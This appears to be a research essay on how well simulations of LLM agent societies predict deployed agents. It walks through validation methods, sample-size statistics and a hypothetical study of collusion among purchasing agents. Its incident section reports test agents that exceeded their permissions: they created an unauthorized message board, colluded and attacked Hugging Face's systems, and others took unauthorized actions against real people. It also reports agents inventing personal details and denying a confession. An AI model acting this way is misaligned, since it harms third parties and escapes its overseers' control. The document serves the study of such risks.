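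Researchers can also check a simulated environment separately from the agents. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated customers from six months of real sales at 99 vending machines. To test them, they set the model's data-based parameters using only earlier records, stocked the simulated shelves to match the real ones, and predicted eight weeks of sales at 67 machines. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the real total. Weekly errors for individual machines added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's average from the previous four weeks.

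This is predictive validity, but only for what customers buy at normal prices. Shi and colleagues chose how sensitive the simulated customers are to price and did not test that choice. In their formula, a 10% price rise makes a product between 20% and 28% less attractive, depending on the site. If real customers are less sensitive than this, an agent could learn in AutoVend to set prices too low.

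### A market with three rehearsals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a closer match between simulated and real markets. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and an agent then traded for each of them without further instructions. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel but carried out the deals from only one run, and the employees didn't know which until they had filled in a survey about the results. In that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods.

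Because the agents worked the same way in all four markets, the design rules out most of the differences between Vending-Bench and the shop. It can also show what happens when people have to accept the deals their agents make. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Two agents invented details about their lives while arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and the employees went through with it.

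The main finding, however, comes from the markets that didn't count, where agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than those on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The real market had only Opus agents, so no one lost money by having a weaker agent. The result probably holds for a similar office market, since the agents had no way to tell which run was real. It is less certain to hold in markets where people can step in, for example by refusing a bad price.

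### What the AI Village shares with simulations

The agents in the AI Village have real email and web access, so researchers can compare them with simulated groups. Kozobarich points out several parallels. In the simulated world TerraLingua, written records helped later agents only when those agents used them. The Village's agents also write guides and histories, but their successors rarely read them. In an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time on procedure than on policy. In five minutes, agents in the Village similarly expanded a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with sensor data and a story chain across continents.

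Another experiment found that agents adopt false memories when others in the group support them with persuasive evidence. Something similar happened in the Village during a game with secret saboteurs. An agent accidentally confessed in the group chat, then denied it. The agent that had noticed the confession apologized for spreading "unverified information", although the message was in the logs.

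These parallels suggest that some group failures are not artefacts of a particular simulation. But Kozobarich picked them out afterwards from a project that has run for more than a year, and a long enough record will contain something that resembles almost any experiment. Working out how often simulations predicted correctly would also mean counting the simulated results that never appeared in the Village. The simulations had no outsiders. The Village agents' inflated story about a charity mattered because they told it to real people.

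### Coordination that nobody had asked for

In August 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were testing separately from one another had begun to work together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes security tests in July in which agents set up a shared message board without permission, divided up work and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

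The British case was smaller. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and material that agent had left behind.

Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 of this kind of failure, in which groups develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual" (quoted in Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). They were right about the kind of danger, but their warning gave no date, setting or rate, so it couldn't have turned out wrong and can't be scored as a forecast.

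The closest thing to an earlier simulation was OpenAI's own training, which uses simulated tasks. OpenAI's investigation found rare cases in training of agents communicating through channels they weren't supposed to use. The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent asked others for a missing file. The most serious kinds of unauthorized communication became more common during one training run. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. The repairs incidentally erased the earlier messages, and agents in the security tests set up a new message board on 8 July. The behavior had appeared in simulated tasks about two months before the attack, but nobody had used it to make a forecast.

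Only after agents attacked Hugging Face in July did OpenAI build a test for part of the problem, measuring how often a model compromises computer infrastructure during the same security exercise. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product, so testing without these protections could greatly overestimate the danger to ordinary users. However, the agents in the July attack were running without them, so a test that included them would have missed the danger.

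AISI writes that it had not anticipated behavior this extensive or severe and cannot yet say how likely it is elsewhere. Neither organization's account mentions an earlier simulation in which separate agents set up their own channel. Anderson mentions earlier simulated studies of how harmful instructions or ideas spread between agents, including a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risk easy to reduce with current methods. Anderson suggests that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really spread.

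Most simulated societies could not have produced this result, because their designers decide which agents can talk to each other. Agents in a simulated market may collude over a private channel, but the designers provided that channel. To find out whether isolated agents will create one themselves, researchers have to give them a shared resource that nobody intended for messages and see whether they use it to communicate.

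### Incidents don't give a rate

The percentages in the disclosures are hard to interpret as rates of coordination. Wijk and colleagues' figures imply that between about 1% and 6% of the OpenAI agents used the message board. But once the board existed, each new arrival was more likely to join in because the agents influenced one another, so the 1,200 agents are closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones. In the AISI exercise, 9 of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%) involved unauthorized action, compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts include every kind of unauthorized action, not just coordination.

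Both cases came from security tests with weakened safeguards and very hard or impossible tasks. They became public because somebody noticed them, investigated and chose to publish. AISI noticed unusual network traffic, which a less conspicuous agent might not have caused. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that this summer's incidents had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. Similar incidents elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

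If N groups of agents could have coordinated without permission, a share r did so, and a share d of those cases became public, then the expected number of known incidents is

N × r × d

Two known incidents are consistent with 1,000 such groups, of which 2% coordinated, and a tenth of those cases coming to light. They are equally consistent with a million groups, a coordination rate of 0.0004%, and half the cases coming to light. Nobody outside the companies knows the number of groups (N), and the fraction of cases that come to light (d) is unknown to everyone, so even if a simulation had predicted a precise rate of coordination, nobody could have checked it.

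## What evidence does each kind of claim about deployed agents need?

When OpenAI and AISI disclosed that agents they were testing separately had begun to work together, they showed that this can happen, though not how often. People make at least four kinds of claim about deployed agents, and evidence that is enough for one may be far too little for another. The examples here concern purchasing agents, which buy supplies for their companies:

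| Claim | Example | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior can occur | Purchasing agents can agree to hold prices down | One fully recorded run with a realistic set-up |
| This causes it | They agree because they can message one another | Repeated runs with and without the cause, in several configurations, and tests of rival explanations |
| It occurs at this rate | They do so in 3% of weeks | Runs sampled from real deployment conditions, a margin of error, and a check against deployment records |
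| This intervention will reduce it | Switching off messages will halve the rate | A comparison in deployment, with and without the intervention |

### What one run can show

Suppose a researcher publishes the complete record of a simulated week in which two firms' purchasing agents agree never to offer a supplier more than $10 a unit. If the agents had realistic instructions and tools, this shows that such agents can collude, even if they rarely do. Readers need the complete record to check whether the researcher told the agents to collude or a software fault produced the result.

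*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* argues that even exploratory work should show that a result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. This requirement is too strict for a claim that a behavior is merely possible, but reasonable for a claim that AI agents in general collude.

The same record can't show why the agents colluded, because there is no run without the suspected cause to compare it with. The agents' explanations don't establish the cause either, since Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its action.

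The record also doesn't show how often a behavior occurs. A behavior that occurs in 5% of runs has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs, so a researcher who publishes the most striking of 50 transcripts will usually have an example of it. Li and Tao complain that studies seldom measure how much their runs differ. Nobody tried an intervention during that week, so the record contains no evidence that one would work.

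A researcher can establish a rate without knowing the cause. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of a barometer, which helps people forecast the weather but doesn't produce it. A trial in deployment could also show that an intervention works before anyone understands why. But researchers need to know the cause to predict the effect of an untried intervention, because they have no earlier results to rely on.

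### Showing a cause

Zhao and colleagues grade simulations by how well they support an explanation. A simulation at Level 0 has no defined pattern to reproduce. At Level 1, the researchers have defined a pattern and the simulation produces it. At Level 2, they also state what they think causes the pattern and which part of the simulation stands for which part of the real system. At Level 3, they add evidence for these claims. Zhao and colleagues found that papers often confuse evidence that individual agents work properly with evidence about the group. For example, a test showing that agents remember past deals does little to explain why a market of those agents settles on one price.

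The scale is useful for identifying what a study doesn't report. It is less useful for judging how strong the evidence is, because any relevant evidence is enough for Level 3, so a simulation with one weak test gets the same grade as one with twenty good tests.

Even a controlled comparison can mislead if another part of the simulation hides the effect. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents on a simulated social network are more active when an algorithm chooses their posts than when posts appear in chronological order. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, there was no meaningful difference, because nearly all the agents were close to the limit. When the limit was raised to 20, agents took 16.9 actions with one algorithm and 15.6 without it. Prompting the agents to behave more realistically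 then cut activity to about two actions, and the difference shrank or disappeared. A researcher who tried only one of these versions could have reported either an effect or no effect, depending on the version.

Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison in several configurations, meaning different combinations of models, prompts and market conditions. If the suspected cause has no effect, each configuration is equally likely to point either way, so all k of them agree by chance with probability

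2 × (1/2)^k

If the effect were equally likely to go in either direction in each configuration, independently of the others, five configurations would all agree 6.3% of the time and six would all agree 3.1% of the time. Six is therefore the smallest number for which complete agreement meets the usual 5% standard. Such agreement shows only that the effect has a consistent direction in configurations like these, and it doesn't rule out a rival explanation that applies to all six.

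### How existing proposals grade claims

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* requires modest evidence of robustness for exploratory claims, more for claims about mechanisms, and the most for claims about policies or interventions. It also requires more evidence when the stakes are higher or the simulation is more open-ended. It sets no separate level for claims about rates, although a rate can easily be mistaken for a by-product of an exploratory study.

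To apply these levels, Ye and colleagues propose an audit card with five steps. Researchers state their claim, list the changes that might affect it, fix the tests and the criteria for passing them, report how much the results moved, and then limit the claim accordingly. The verdict is one of four:

- **Robust:** the claim survives the tested changes.
- **Scope-limited:** it holds only under certain real conditions.
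- **Implementation-sensitive:** it depends on choices that should be irrelevant.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence doesn't settle it.

In the paper's own experiments, the claim that agents cooperate stably depended on how the simulation was implemented, and the claim that echo chambers form held only under some conditions.

The verdict depends on which changes the researchers consider irrelevant. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* treats the number of posts agents see as irrelevant, but a critic could argue that seeing more posts is a real cause of echo chambers. Researchers should therefore explain these choices before they see the results, as the card asks.

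Bin Tareaf's three tiers for SILICA have firmer thresholds. A finding reaches Tier 1 if it holds in one model under standard conditions. For Tier 2, the effect must keep its direction in at least 80% of the tested variations, in at least three model families, and must not reverse when the payoffs change. Tier 3 also requires a statistical match with human results and transcripts that fit the mechanism seen in people. No finding reached Tier 3, and only the formation of conventions reached Tier 2. That finding held in exactly three families, two of which, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, come from the same developer. Three developers would be a better minimum, since models from one company may share training data and methods.

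*Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) calls for field-wide adoption of shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation methods, and for researchers to consolidate before they expand further. These changes would make studies easier to compare, but a shared benchmark helps with a particular deployment only if its conditions resemble that deployment. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends matching the depth of validation to the research question. Most of the 21 studies it reviews checked whether agents matched people on average, and fewer checked whether agents varied as much as people do.

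### What should replace the human anchor

Tier 3 makes sense when simulated agents stand in for people, but when the target is a market of AI agents, it can reject an accurate simulation and accept an inaccurate one. Suppose deployed purchasing agents accept 90% of first offers and human buyers accept 40%. A simulation with a 90% acceptance rate would fail Tier 3 because it doesn't match people, even though it matches the deployed agents, while one with a 40% rate would pass despite being wrong about those agents.

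The anchor should instead be a measurement of deployed agents, such as the share of offers they accept or how often they message a competitor. Researchers can keep Bin Tareaf's equivalence test and replace the human figure with one from deployment logs. To test a claim about the mechanism, they can check whether changing the suspected cause has the same effect in deployment as in the simulation.

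Reid and colleagues list many records that could serve as evidence, including agents' actions, their messages to one another and how often they use each tool. Researchers will often need a language model to read the messages, and Reid and colleagues advise rechecking its judgments against those of human readers whenever the system changes. The records can also be unrepresentative, because companies may share only those that make their agents look good.

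Researchers still need human data to check any simulated customers. A company deciding whether to replace its human buyers with agents also needs to know how often those buyers collude.

### A study of purchasing agents

Imagine an online marketplace with 20 product categories, where agents from several firms buy from suppliers. The agents can also message one another so that their firms can resell surplus stock. The marketplace's operator worries that the agents will use these messages to hold down suppliers' prices, and wants to know how often this would happen and whether turning off messaging would help.

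The researchers begin by defining the target as every market week in the coming quarter, where a market week is one product category for one week. They also define the event as an agreement between agents of different firms on a maximum price or on who will buy from which supplier. They count only explicit agreements because similar offers could reflect similar costs.

Next, the researchers list the conditions that might matter, such as the agents' models, the number of buyers, how scarce the goods are, and whether a person approves orders. They draw 120 past market weeks at random from the operator's records and rebuild each one in a copy of the marketplace. Common conditions appear often in a random draw, so the average over the runs estimates the deployed rate without separate weights. Severe shortages may hardly appear in the sample, and if the researchers add runs to cover them, they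 have to give those runs less weight in the average.

Firms will probably refuse to hand over their agents' private instructions, but they could connect the agents to the copy of the marketplace. If a firm declines, the researchers build a substitute agent and report how many runs included one. They also vary the marketplace's text between runs, such as the order of listings and the layout of messages. In additional runs, they replace some agents with ones running on rival models that the firms might adopt next.

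The researchers run each of the 120 market weeks twice, once with messages between buyers and once without. Suppose agreements form in 10% of weeks with messages and 2% without. Before the live trial, they publish these figures as predictions, along with the rules for counting agreements and the result that would prove the predictions wrong. Bin Tareaf similarly deposited an analysis plan in a public archive about three hours before the first recorded run.

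The live trial should limit the harm agents can do, in line with Reid and colleagues' advice to increase exposure in stages. Orders are small, a person approves each one, and the operator blocks any purchase that follows from an agreement. The researchers count every agreement, whether or not it leads to a purchase. Agents may behave differently when a person approves their orders, so the predictions have to come from simulated runs that include such a person.

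The researchers turn messages on in a randomly chosen half of the live market weeks. If the predicted rates are right, the trial needs about 140 market weeks with messages and 140 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes 14 calendar weeks across all 20 categories. This assumes the market weeks are independent. An agent that remembers last week's agreement may keep to it after messages are turned off, so the researchers might have to clear the agents' memories or leave a gap between conditions.

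Live rates of 20% with messages and 5% without would refute the predicted rates but still support switching messages off, at least for the firms that took part. If the live rates were about the same either way, the intervention would have failed in deployment, however well it worked in the simulation.

### No agreements in 120 runs

Suppose instead that none of the 120 simulated market weeks with messages contains an agreement. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)^120. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

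p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 2.5%

The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. Even within this bound, a marketplace with 1,000 market weeks a year could still have 25 agreements a year. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the sample.

The calculation changes if the researchers test six configurations 20 times each. Runs of one configuration share models, prompts and market conditions, so they tend to end alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much. It is 0 if runs of the same configuration are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With N runs in total and m per configuration, the effective sample size is

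N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, this is 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 11. The 120 runs then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. Here is what happens with other designs when ρ is 0.5 and no agreements occur:

| Configurations | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 11 | 23% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 12 | 22% |
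| 24 | 5 | 120 | 40 | 7% |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 80 | 4% |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 | 2.5% |

Doing fifty times as many runs of the same six configurations barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed 6/ρ, or 12. Spreading the original 120 runs over more configurations increases it a great deal. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much one configuration's outcome varies, which a company needs to know about its own agents.

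Researchers can't estimate ρ from runs that all ended the same way, so they have to take it from earlier experiments or try several values. In the worst case, ρ is 1, six configurations count as only six observations, and the upper bound is 39%. Even 120 different market weeks may not be fully independent, because if most of the agents run on one model, a new version could change the outcome in nearly all of those weeks.

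### Too expensive, or too late?

Small research groups may object that they can't afford such studies. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* answers that exploratory claims need only modest checks, and that researchers can focus on the choices most likely to affect their claim and report which ones they left untested. Sarangi and colleagues also consider testing every combination infeasible. They suggest making the smallest comparison that could disprove a hypothesis, then using the result to choose the next comparison.

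Checks can take little computation. The test that overturned Bin Tareaf's first explanation of conventions took only a few hours, but it used small models playing a short game. Suppose each run in the marketplace study has six agents that call a model 500 times each, so the 240 runs need 720,000 calls. At the higher of the 2025 prices that Larooij and Törnberg give, about $100 for 100,000 short calls, the runs would cost about $720. If the agents read fifty times as much text per call, the cost would rise to about $36,000. Many university groups could not afford that, though a company running a marketplace could.

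Testing 120 configurations once each takes no more computing than testing six of them 20 times each. The extra work is in collecting the configurations, which is much easier for the operator than for an outsider. A small group without access to the operator's records can still publish a useful claim about what can occur or what causes it, and leave others to estimate how often it occurs.

The objection about time is harder to answer. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues think the field is growing too fast for researchers to widely adopt common standards. They found 4,200 Google Scholar results for "LLM social simulation" from the first three months of 2026. Models also change quickly, so some agents in a 14-week trial may be running on a new version before the trial ends.

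Much of the work can be reused, however, because the copy of the marketplace, the sampled conditions and the rules for counting agreements don't depend on the model. Researchers can therefore repeat the simulated part within days of a model's release. Each live trial also shows how far off the simulation's predictions were. After several trials, the operator would know how much to trust the next prediction, as OpenAI is starting to learn from its deployment simulations of ChatGPT.

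Researchers should name the model versions they tested and say which changes would require a new test. Until that test is complete, the operator could keep messaging between buyers off by default. Firms would lose some resale opportunities, but the operator wouldn't have to rely on an outdated estimate of how often their agents collude.
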